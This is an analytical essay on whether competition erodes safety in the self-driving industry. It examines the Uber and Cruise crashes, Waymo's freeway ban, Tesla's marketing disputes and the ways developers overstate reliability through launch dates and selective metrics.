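Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, found a different pattern in a later study of 915 accidents at 133 airlines between 1990 and 2007. Airlines were most likely to have an accident when their results were very close to their financial targets. Every 10% by which they missed or beat the target was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. He found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents.

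Madsen found that airlines far below their profit targets were safer than those just short of them, which seems to conflict with the idea that the poorest firms are the least careful. This doesn't directly contradict Rose, however, because Madsen compared airlines with their own targets, and an airline that makes very little money can still be close to a low target. His explanation is that people take risks, often without noticing, to reach a goal that is close. If he is right, a developer that has almost reached a launch date or a funding milestone may be more worrying than one that has already missed it.

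Both findings come from an industry where strict safety rules limit how far an airline can cut back. The effect could be larger where the rules are weaker. But airlines fly aircraft that other companies designed and regulators approved, while a self-driving developer is still trying to make its product work.

### When safety helps a firm compete

Spending on safety can slow a firm down, but in self-driving much of the work that makes a car safer also makes it a better product. A car that recognizes a construction zone, for example, is both safer and less likely to get stuck in one. Koopman calls meeting the safety requirements of passengers, cities and other road users "table stakes" for long-term success, although he thinks the pressure to survive in the short term works against it.

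The racing model can show how much this overlap matters. Suppose safety work adds enough capability to make up for half the speed a team gives up for it. Each unit of safety then sets a team back half as much, which has the same effect as doubling μ. For five teams that know only their own capability, with μ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 33%. If safety work made up for all the lost speed, no team would have a reason to skimp on it.

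Competition can even raise spending on safety if customers choose the safest supplier. Firms would then try to outspend each other on safety, as they do on quality in Sutton's theory. Rose lists several ways a safer airline can benefit, including higher fares, lower insurance premiums and lower wages, because passengers, insurers and staff all have reason to avoid a dangerous airline. But they can avoid dangerous airlines only if they can tell which ones are dangerous. An airline that knows more about its own safety than they do may spend too little on it.

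Drug companies compete hard too, but they must prove that a medicine is safe before they can sell it. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), this approval process, along with liability, insurance and patients' preference for proven medicines, prevents a race to the bottom on safety. Buyers don't have to detect rare side effects themselves, because a regulator has already made the company look for them.

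Safety and product quality overlap most for failures that customers can see. Passengers notice when a robotaxi brakes for no reason, so fixing that fault wins business. They can't notice a fault that would kill someone once in 500 million miles, so a developer that spends $30 million removing it may have no visible improvement to offer them. At high reliability, each additional nine (such as going from 99.99% to 99.999%) shifts more of the work from faults customers notice to faults they don't.

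When safety work becomes more effective, a firm may use part of the improvement to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept the same pace. Instead, they put more computing power into capability research, and the chance falls only to 66%.

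## Did self-driving companies pay for being unsafe?

Neglecting safety is a poor way to compete if one bad crash can put a company out of business. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this has been true of self-driving. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that market success in the industry "has been strongly correlated with safety", and they think the link is causal.

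They give four cases. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture and expanded cautiously, leads on safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety results and was about to close when they wrote. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and they say Uber was forced to sell it. Tesla has also been aggressive, and they leave open how much that will hurt the company.

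Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect markets to do this on their own. They write that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, in industries from steamboats to meatpacking, because companies could leave other people to bear the cost of accidents. The races ended when regulation shifted that cost to the companies. They call regulation's role in self-driving "small but helpful". The rules were light and several agencies shared responsibility, but companies always knew they could lose their licenses.

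If rivalry caused the safety lapses behind the Uber and Cruise crashes, competition was eroding safety. But there was also pressure against such lapses if they then ruined the companies.

### The Uber crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with an Uber operator behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash almost second by second from the car's logs.

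The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough for the car to stop. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and later as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, even though the company trained its operators to watch for them and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

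The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, in case the alarm was false. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the crash, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car sounded an alert and hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The Volvo also had its own automatic braking, which might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, according to Volvo's simulations. Uber had switched this off during self-driving because its radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other. After the crash, Uber fixed this by changing its radar's frequency.

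The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Uber had a camera pointed at her, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, even though the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one about five months before the crash.

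The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing causes, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division and no safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

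### Was Uber trying to catch up?

The NTSB did not mention competition in any of its 19 findings. But its job was to explain the crash and prevent another, and it did not investigate Uber's commercial motives. Most of the evidence about those motives comes from employees and leaked documents.

Uber was certainly behind Waymo. Its cars were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona, while Waymo reported about 5,600 miles in California, according to New York Times figures relayed by 12News. That is a 430-fold gap, or more than two and a half nines. The comparison is rough because the roads were different and companies don't all count interventions in the same way, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that Uber still planned to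 launch a service in Arizona by the end of 2018. The Times reporter who obtained the documents told Cheddar that Uber was "racing to catch up".

The clearest trade of safety for speed was Uber's move to one operator per car. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it run more test vehicles, and that a new tablet had made the work simple enough for one person. Some employees had objected on safety grounds. At the time, the industry treated miles driven as a measure of progress, so a company trying to catch up had a strong reason to spread its operators across more cars. But a company with no rivals would also want to collect data faster and more cheaply.

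The evidence about braking is more mixed. Seven current and former employees of the unit told Business Insider in 2018 that its leaders feared Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would cancel the project. They said the leaders wanted to impress him with a smooth demonstration ride planned for about April. In November 2017, a product document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a public demonstration at the end of 2018. Two days later, engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency.

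In their email, the engineers gave safety as the reason, since sudden maneuvers could startle other drivers and the operator was supposed to take over in a real emergency. Uber later gave the NTSB a similar explanation, saying it wanted to avoid extreme reactions to false alarms. One employee noted that gentler responses might also make for a smoother ride. Uber could have had both motives, and the timing alone can't show how much the demonstration mattered.

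*Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a commentary on the crash, argues that the project's existence depended on that ride. Business Insider reported, citing the Times, that Khosrowshahi had considered ending the program but decided it had long-term value. If the unit's leaders still feared closure, they had as little to lose from an accident as the owners of a start-up that is almost out of money. Competition with Waymo had put the project in danger, but the immediate pressure came from inside Uber.

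Bad management is another explanation, and it could have led Uber to ignore warnings even without rivals. Employees said that teams didn't know which features other teams had disabled, and that the company gave bonuses for hitting milestones quickly. Uber said only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had ended them. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) reports that top managers had also received an email warning of frequent accidents before Herzberg's death.

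Competition therefore probably contributed to Uber's decision to drop the second operator, and it may have contributed to the braking decision. There is no good evidence that competition explains why Uber switched off the Volvo's own system, though a company in less of a hurry might have fixed the radar problem before testing on public roads.

### What the crash cost Uber

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona suspended its permission eight days after the crash. Uber resumed testing in December 2018, after nine months, but in November 2019 it was still limiting itself to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Business Insider reported that the unit was spending at least $600 million a year. At that rate, it spent about $450 million during the nine months off the road.

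Uber settled with Herzberg's family. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

In April 2019, just over a year after the crash, Toyota, the parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $1 billion in Uber's self-driving unit, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. Uber did not sell the unit until December 2020, after the pandemic had damaged its main business. Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to call safety "a factor" in Uber's failure, because the crash delayed Uber when it was already far behind. But the 2019 investment makes it hard to argue that the crash forced the sale.

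### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, which Cruise called unavoidable, and then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision and did not detect that she was underneath (Fortune, 2024), so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

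The next day Cruise met officials from the city, the state and NHTSA. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later reviewed those meetings for Cruise and GM, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's findings with California's utilities commission, which regulates robotaxi services. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings. The staff who briefed officials planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud.

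Cruise left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA that afternoon, and did not correct the omission in another report ten days after the crash. It later admitted to providing a false record to influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. But Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on the day of the first report, which suggests it was not trying to hide the dragging from that agency.

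Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting news stories that blamed their car for the initial collision. The lawyers criticized "poor leadership" and "mistakes in judgment" (Fortune, 2024) and described an antagonistic attitude to regulators (Electrek, 2024).

The review is limited evidence about motives. The reviewers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators. They also left the evaluation of Cruise's safety processes to people with engineering expertise, so their findings can help explain what Cruise told officials but can't show whether it had put too many cars on the road too soon.

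The New York Times also reported in November 2023 that Cruise insiders blamed a culture of putting speed before safety, and that the company's chief executive wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated Lyft. The report supports Shladover's complaint about Cruise's priorities and is direct evidence of rivalry. But it doesn't show that rivalry caused the software to misread the crash, which began when a human-driven car knocked someone into the Cruise car's path. A slower company's software could also have misread such an unusual crash.

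Rivalry is an even weaker explanation for the omissions, because a company with no competitors would also want to correct a damaging news story. The engineer Dan Luu, who published an abridged and annotated version of the Quinn report, thinks the conduct it condemns is normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies would have been. If he is right, Cruise followed the industry's normal practice in a business where regulators expected much more openness.

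### What Cruise paid

The DMV, the state agency that licenses driverless cars, suspended Cruise's permits on October 24. It said the cars were dangerous and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December.

The fines were tiny compared with GM's spending on Cruise. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 to settle the criminal charge (Hope, 2024, *Cruise Fined Another $500K for Filing False Crash Report*), $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to the utilities commission. The commission could have fined it $1.5 million, and Cruise had first offered $75,000. Together, the three penalties equaled about nine hours of GM's spending on Cruise. Even with the settlement for the injured woman, reportedly at least $8 million, the total was less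 than two days' spending.

Delay was far more expensive than the fines. To break even on five more years of funding, GM would have needed Cruise to be worth about $13 billion at the end. A suspension that added a sixth year would have raised that to about $16.4 billion. A regulator that can stop the cars therefore has much more influence over a developer than one that can only impose fines of this size.

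GM agreed to put another $850 million into Cruise in June 2024 and did not end the robotaxi program until that December. It cited the time and money still needed, and more than a year without a driverless service had added to both. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore convincing when they claim that losing the license was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo. It is less clear whether Cruise was punished for being unsafe or for being less than candid. The DMV objected to both, so nobody can know whether a frank account on October 3 would have saved the permits.

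### Safe companies that failed, and Tesla

Starsky Robotics developed trucks that drove themselves on highways, while remote staff drove them at each end of the trip. In June 2019 it ran one on a Florida highway with nobody on board. A funding round fell through that November, and Starsky closed in early 2020. Its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, wrote afterward that the company had put a lot of work into safety but that investors were more excited by new features.

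This is a founder's account of his own company's failure, and he also blamed slow progress in machine learning, which had disappointed investors across the field. But his complaint makes economic sense, because an investor watching a demonstration can't tell which of two trucks has had more safety work.

Argo AI also had a good reputation for safety, and no crash like Uber's or Cruise's. Ford and Volkswagen closed it anyway because profits were too far off. A clean record spares a developer a suspension, but it doesn't otherwise shorten the wait for profits. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that being unsafe makes a company fail, even though safe companies can also fail for other reasons. That is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than a strong correlation between safety and success.

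Tesla is a harder case for the view that being unsafe hurts self-driving companies, because it has a reputation for taking risks and is still growing. Critics have often accused it of using its customers as test drivers. At the end of 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation into Autopilot, it recalled about two million cars, but it could deliver the fix as a software update. In 2025 a Florida jury ordered it to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving a car using Autopilot. Over the following year it opened robotaxi services in several more cities.

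Tesla may yet face greater consequences, as Narayanan and Kapoor allowed when they wrote that the cost "remains to be seen". For now, customers who use its driver assistance protect it by taking part of the blame when their cars crash. Uber benefited in the same way in Tempe, where prosecutors charged the operator and not the company. Cruise's passengers could not share the blame because they were not driving, and any developer that removes the driver loses the same protection.

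### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo has by far the strongest public safety record of any robotaxi company, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by its own count. Yet in November 2026, the California DMV called its freeway driving an imminent hazard. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) describes the two incidents the DMV cited. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

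Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, then suspended them in May 2026 after its cars entered freeway construction zones. It recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles and began restoring the rides in late July. When the same kind of failure recurred, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless rides and driverless testing on every freeway in the state, starting November 11. Waymo must now show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Nusca notes that it can still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

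Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries on US 101. The ban is therefore evidence that regulators can act before a disaster when a repeated failure puts road workers at risk. It also doesn't contradict Waymo's safety record, which leaves out freeways, because a car can be much safer than a human driver on city streets and still handle a closed freeway lane badly.

Even so, the ban complicates the idea that safer companies do better. Regulators respond to specific failures they can see, and the company with the most cars on the road has the most chances to have them. A smaller rival with a worse failure rate might not yet have encountered a closed freeway lane. The penalty was at least proportionate, since Waymo kept its city service, while Cruise had lost its whole driverless service in California.

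### What made punishment possible

There is little evidence that customers punished these companies. Uber wasn't carrying passengers in its test cars at the time of the crash, and the DMV took Cruise's cars off the road before its passengers had much chance to stop using them. The public learned of Waymo's freeway ban only when a newspaper reported it on November 17, six days after it took effect. The penalties that Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to "the market" came mostly from a regulator, and then from an owner who no longer wanted to pay.

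The regulators could act because a car crash is hard to hide and its cause is fairly easy to establish. It happens on a public street, often in front of witnesses, and the car records what its sensors detected and what its software did. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where people still dispute whether recommendation algorithms cause the harms they are blamed for. They think this difference helps explain why social media companies have faced less pressure to make their products safe.

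But the car's records belong to the company. The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another government agency, not from Cruise. Because several agencies were looking at the same crash, the DMV did not stay uninformed for long. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for multiple regulators, though a company that withheld the full video from all of them might have hidden the dragging for longer.

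Regulators also need the power to stop the cars, and the will to use it. In December 2016, California regulators quickly ended Uber's tests in San Francisco after its cars ran red lights there. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which had no process for approving such tests on safety grounds and took no action against the company until after Herzberg's death. The NTSB listed Arizona's weak oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash. It also criticized NHTSA for relying on voluntary safety reports. By late 2019, only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had permission to test in California alone.

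The Uber case therefore supports both views of competition. California's quick response was a penalty that could discourage a company from neglecting safety. But Uber could avoid most of that penalty by moving its cars to another state that was willing to take them, and it kept testing with software that was not ready.

### Did rivals pay too?

A crash is a shared hazard if it makes people afraid of every company's cars. Surveys by AAA, the American motoring club, suggest that this happened after the Uber crash. The share of American drivers who said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018. The crash was probably not the only cause, because a Tesla driver using Autopilot died in California five days after Herzberg. There was no similar jump after the Cruise crash, perhaps because many people were already wary. The share was 68% in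 early 2023 and 66% a year later.

Some rivals also changed their plans. Toyota briefly paused its own tests on American public roads after Herzberg's death. Waymo and GM kept testing.

The effect on funding is harder to find. Ten weeks after the Uber crash, SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise. A year after the Cruise crash, Waymo raised $5.6 billion. Both companies might have raised more, or on better terms, without the crashes, but investors didn't treat one company's failure as proof that the whole industry was unsafe. California regulators also distinguished between companies, letting Waymo expand its paid service to Los Angeles five months after the Cruise crash.

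A rival's crash can even help a company, as Cruise's helped Waymo in San Francisco. The net effect probably depends on whether outsiders can tell the companies apart. Waymo had a record of millions of driverless miles in 2023, while a start-up with a short record would have found it harder to persuade people that it was safer than Cruise. If that is right, the harm a crash does to other companies falls mostly on newcomers, including careful ones.

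### Too few companies to settle it

Narayanan and Kapoor's four cases cannot establish a correlation by themselves. Two of the four companies, Waymo and Tesla, are still developing robotaxis. If safety had no effect at all and chance had picked the two survivors, Waymo would have been one of them half the time. Adding Argo AI and Starsky makes the pattern disappear:

| Company | Reputation for safety | Outcome |
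|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Good | Leads the American market |
| Argo AI | Good | Closed in 2022 |
| Starsky Robotics | Good, by its founder's account | Closed in 2020 |
| Tesla | Poor | Still growing |
| Uber's unit | Poor | Handed to Aurora in 2020 |
| Cruise | Poor | Lost its funding in 2024 |

One of the three companies with a good reputation survived, and so did one of the three with a poor one. Six companies are far too few to tell whether safety affected survival. If safe developers were twice as likely to survive, with a 70% chance against 35%, a study would need about 30 companies of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The industry has never had that many well-documented developers, and another choice of six could easily have produced a different result.

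Studying more companies would not fully settle whether being unsafe hurt them, because safety and success can have the same cause. Waymo started in 2009 with Google's money, which paid for both careful testing and a long wait for commercial success. Uber's software was years behind, which made its cars more dangerous and its business less promising. A company with weak technology may have more crashes and fail sooner even if nobody punishes it for the crashes.

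## Why developers overstate reliability

Outsiders often learn that a developer's technology is weak only after a crash or a closure. Until then, they mostly see demonstrations. Suppose one company's car makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 miles and another's once in a million. On a 20-mile demonstration, the worse car has a 99.8% chance of making no dangerous mistakes. Over 100 such rides, the chance is still 82%. A developer that has spent years removing rare faults can therefore look no better than one that hasn't.

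### When buyers can't see quality

The economist George Akerlof explained what this does to a market in a 1970 paper about used cars. Suppose half the used cars in a town are sound and half are lemons. A sound car is worth $10,000 to its owner and $12,000 to a buyer, and a lemon is worth $4,000 to its owner and $5,000 to a buyer. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value to a buyer, $8,500. Owners of sound cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons reach the market and the price falls to $5,000 or less.

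Investors in self-driving companies have the same problem with failure rates. Money spent on fixing a fault too rare to appear in a demonstration won't impress them, as Starsky's founder complained. Safety slogans don't help them, because a careless company can use the same ones. In June 2023, four months before one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, Cruise wrote on its website that "Safety never takes a backseat", according to Koopman.

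Launch dates sound informative, so backers who rely on them can end up funding a developer that overstates its progress. Suppose two firms are both eight years from a working robotaxi. Development costs each firm $2 billion a year, and the finished robotaxi will be worth $20 billion. One firm says it needs eight years and the other says two, and backers have only those dates to tell the firms apart. At a discount rate of 10%, the two-year plan appears to be worth $12.7 billion more than it costs, while the eight-year plan loses $2 billion, so backers fund the firm that promised two years.

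After two years, that firm still needs six more years. Its backers may feel cheated, but the $4 billion they spent is gone, and finishing is now worth about $2 billion more than it will cost. They should keep paying even if they now know the truth, so the firm only needed them to believe the false date until it was past its break-even point.

Experienced backers might learn to multiply every time estimate by four. They would then correctly read "two years" as eight, but they would also read an honest firm's "eight years" as 32, so the honest firm would have to exaggerate too in order to be believed.

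### Honest mistakes

A speaker overclaims by saying more than the evidence they have at the time supports, even if they sincerely believe it. A forecast that was reasonable given that evidence is not an overclaim just because it turned out wrong.

Early progress can easily lead developers to honestly underestimate how long high reliability will take. A team that raises its car's success rate from 50% to 90% in a year has gained 40 percentage points and has only ten left, so one more year seems more than enough. But that gain is only about 0.7 nines, and the team needs four more nines to reach 99.999%, which would take nearly six years at the same pace.

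The boldest forecast also tends to get the most attention. Suppose ten teams are all eight years from success, and their honest estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of three years. On average, the most optimistic team will predict success in about three and a half years. If that team gets the headlines and the money, the public hears a date that is much too early, even though no team lied.

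In August 2026 Waymo warned of a "false summit" in self-driving, which Electrek took as a criticism of Tesla's hope of upgrading driver assistance into a robotaxi. Waymo also argued that newer AI offers no shortcut, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has an interest in saying so, since a shortcut would help its rivals catch up.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus publicly raised doubts about how self-driving cars would handle rare situations in a 2016 interview. His *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* (2023) quotes that interview beside a newspaper article from 2016 that began "Autonomous cars have arrived". Critics can overstate their case too. Marcus called it insane to scale up robotaxis without a solution to edge cases. Events at Cruise soon supported his view, but Waymo's injury record since then has not.

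The best way to tell an honest mistake from an overclaim is to compare a company's public statements with its internal documents from the same time. Outsiders can seldom do this without a leak or a lawsuit, but they can check whether the company tells regulators the same thing as its customers, and whether it becomes less certain after missing a target date. They can also hold the company to a higher standard for claims about what its product does today, because it can test those claims.

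### The missed dates

| Developer | What it announced | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GM | Robotaxis in 2019 | Missed the date, and stopped funding robotaxis in 2024 |
| Tesla | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | First rides in 2025, and more than 1,300 vehicles by late 2026 |
| Baidu | Driverless cars on sale to consumers by 2020 | Runs a robotaxi service instead |
| Ford | A fleet with no steering wheels or pedals by 2021 | Closed Argo AI in 2022 |
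| Lyft | Most rides in fully autonomous cars by 2021 | Sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |

If each company had independently been as likely to be early as late, all five would have been late only about 3% of the time. But the sample is biased, since journalists collected several of these promises because they had failed. The errors also weren't independent, because the whole industry misjudged the same problem. Even the Carnegie Mellon researchers of 1995, who had no robotaxi service to finance, were too optimistic.

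Ford and GM probably believed their dates, at least roughly, since each spent billions of dollars trying to meet them.

Tesla has missed dates for longer than the others and keeps setting new ones. Musk has told buyers since 2016 that their own cars would one day drive them without supervision. In October 2026 Tesla gave the second quarter of 2027 as the new date for letting owners use Full Self-Driving (FSD), its more advanced driver assistance, unsupervised (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). Even then, owners could only add their cars to Tesla's robotaxi fleet, which mostly serves small parts of a few cities.

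Six weeks later, Musk told shareholders he was 99% confident that driverless Teslas would work "everywhere on Earth next year". *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that this was his own forecast, not company guidance. Tesla's shares trade at about 196 times the earnings analysts expect for 2027, so shareholders could lose a lot of money if forecasts like this prove wrong.

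Someone who is 99% confident should be wrong about once in 100 forecasts. Musk's "for sure" forecast in 2019 was wrong by years, and he missed another rollout target in 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla vs. Waymo Continued, & Elon Musk's Big 2025 Robotaxi Rollout Miss* (2025). His record doesn't justify 99% confidence, so the new forecast is an overclaim even if he believes it.

Musk may well believe his own claims. A writer at Electrek thinks that he sometimes really expects success soon, but is also willing to mislead people about how far ahead Tesla is. Musk says that safety limits the rollout, and that Tesla is expanding "while trying to ensure that we do not harm anyone" (quoted in *More On Robotaxis*, 2026). Tesla could have met some of its target dates by removing the safety monitors from its cars sooner, but it didn't. By August 2026, its Austin fleet seemed to be running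 without them (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*).

### Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Tesla's product names are easier to judge than its forecasts because they describe something already on sale. From May 2021, its website said its driving system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not do that then or in late 2025, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

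The DMV brought its case in November 2023. Tesla then changed one name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In November 2025 a judge proposed suspending the company's licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV agreed in December that the names were misleading, but it shelved the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot". Tesla dropped that name from its California marketing and avoided suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

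Tesla has also sued to overturn the finding. It says the DMV "wrongfully and baselessly" labeled it a false advertiser and never proved that the names deceived consumers, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. The company has a point that a name alone doesn't show what buyers believed, especially when the website tells them to supervise the car. That defense is much weaker for the "no action required" sentence.

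In a separate California rulemaking, Tesla argued that its supervised cars weren't autonomous and should stay outside the rules for autonomous vehicles. Yet it also opposed a proposal to stop supervised services from calling themselves "self-driving" or "robotaxis", terms that suggest the cars are autonomous.

European regulators got Tesla to rename its system sooner, because Tesla needs their approval before it can sell it. Dutch officials approved the system in April 2026 and said that such a car "is not self-driving". By October Tesla was calling it "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites but kept the old name in the United States, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

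The Florida verdict came from a crash in Key Largo in April 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot when he bent down to look for his dropped phone. His car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit two people standing beside a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 jurors found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

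Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement. It later objected that jurors should not have heard Musk's public claims about Autopilot, but the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Electrek, 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation supports Tesla on appeal, and its *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. Three states have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages.

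The car's design was also in dispute, so the verdict is not purely a judgment on marketing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) describes a brief objecting that the case would force carmakers to adopt non-standard features.

A California case came closer to testing Tesla's marketing on its own. It arose from a 2023 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck, killing the driver. In May 2025 the judge called the name "Autopilot" misleading and let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation go ahead, partly because of Musk's public statements. Tesla settled on confidential terms in September 2026, shortly before a jury could decide, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

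### Accurate numbers that mislead

A company can also overstate its reliability without saying anything false. For years the usual measure of progress was miles per disengagement, the average distance a self-driving test car covers before its operator or software switches off the automation. Suppose a car has one disengagement every 10,000 miles on quiet suburban roads and one every 100 miles downtown. If 90% of its test miles are suburban, it averages about 920 miles per disengagement. If 99% are suburban, the same software averages about 5,000.

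The measure can also reward careless testing. An operator who waits to see whether the car handles a problem may record fewer disengagements than one who takes over at the first sign of trouble. Uber was too far behind Waymo for this to explain the gap, but outsiders can learn very little from a twofold difference between companies.

Tesla has compared cars using Full Self-Driving with cars driven by people alone. Drivers using the software are also watching the road, so this compares a person with software to a person without it. In the earlier example, an attentive driver cuts the software's dangerous mistakes from one every 1,000 miles to one every 100,000. If people driving alone make one every 50,000 miles, the supervised car makes half as many as they do, but the same car without a driver would make 50 times as many.

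In October 2026 Musk said that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". He was responding to a chart that, as Lambert points out, compared Tesla's best week in Austin with Waymo's average there from the spring. Waymo was still far ahead nationally.

Critics can choose misleading numbers too. In early 2026, Electrek estimated that Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers. But the crashes in Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* include a car backing into a pole or tree at 1 mph and a collision with a bus while the Tesla was stopped. Drivers often don't report crashes this minor, so the real gap may be smaller.

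Driverless mileage also doesn't measure how often the software needs remote assistance. A car that needs help every ten miles can log the same total as one that needs it every 1,000 miles. Marcus noted in 2023 that every self-driving car on public roads had a person either on board or watching remotely. Yet many people still seemed unaware of remote assistance in early 2026, judging by Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*. Senator Ed Markey warned in that article that hostile actors could take over overseas assistance centers. In December 2026 Musk said that Tesla's staff move stuck cars remotely, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

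### Ways to check the claims

Regulators can require companies to report crashes, which gives outsiders some facts that a company would rather not publish. But the company still writes the report, and Cruise left the dragging out of its report. Crash reports also miss dangerous behavior that happens to hurt nobody. And a company may be able to avoid a disclosure rule altogether. Lambert says Tesla keeps a safety driver in its Bay Area cars because it doesn't want to give California the data required for anything above Level 2.

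Publishing mileage and crashes alongside a human benchmark is more useful if the benchmark covers similar roads, weather, traffic and vehicles. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman credits the industry with some progress on this but thinks a good average can still hide a serious problem. He imagines robotaxis cutting American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but with all those still killed being children in school-zone crosswalks. Deaths are also too rare to show quickly whether the vehicles are safer than human drivers, and each software update makes the old data less relevant.

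Voluntary publication could in theory be enough. If the safest company publishes its record, investors will assume the silent ones are worse, which gives the next safest a reason to publish, and so on. This works only if investors treat silence as bad news and companies publish comparable figures. Tesla reports its robotaxi mileage weekly and Waymo reports quarterly, and the Austin chart shows how easily people can misuse the difference.

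Independent auditors can use internal logs and emails to tell an honest mistake from an overclaim. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor and sets the scope of the audit. Cruise's outside lawyers, for example, examined what the company had told officials but left its safety engineering to others. An auditor appointed by a regulator would be more independent, but still couldn't measure the rate of a failure that hasn't happened yet.

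Lawsuits over marketing can be expensive, but they are slow. More than six years passed between the Key Largo crash and the verdict, and Tesla has not exhausted its appeals. The $243 million verdict equals about a year of payments from 205,000 Full Self-Driving subscribers at the usual $99 a month. Confidential settlements also keep evidence from the public.

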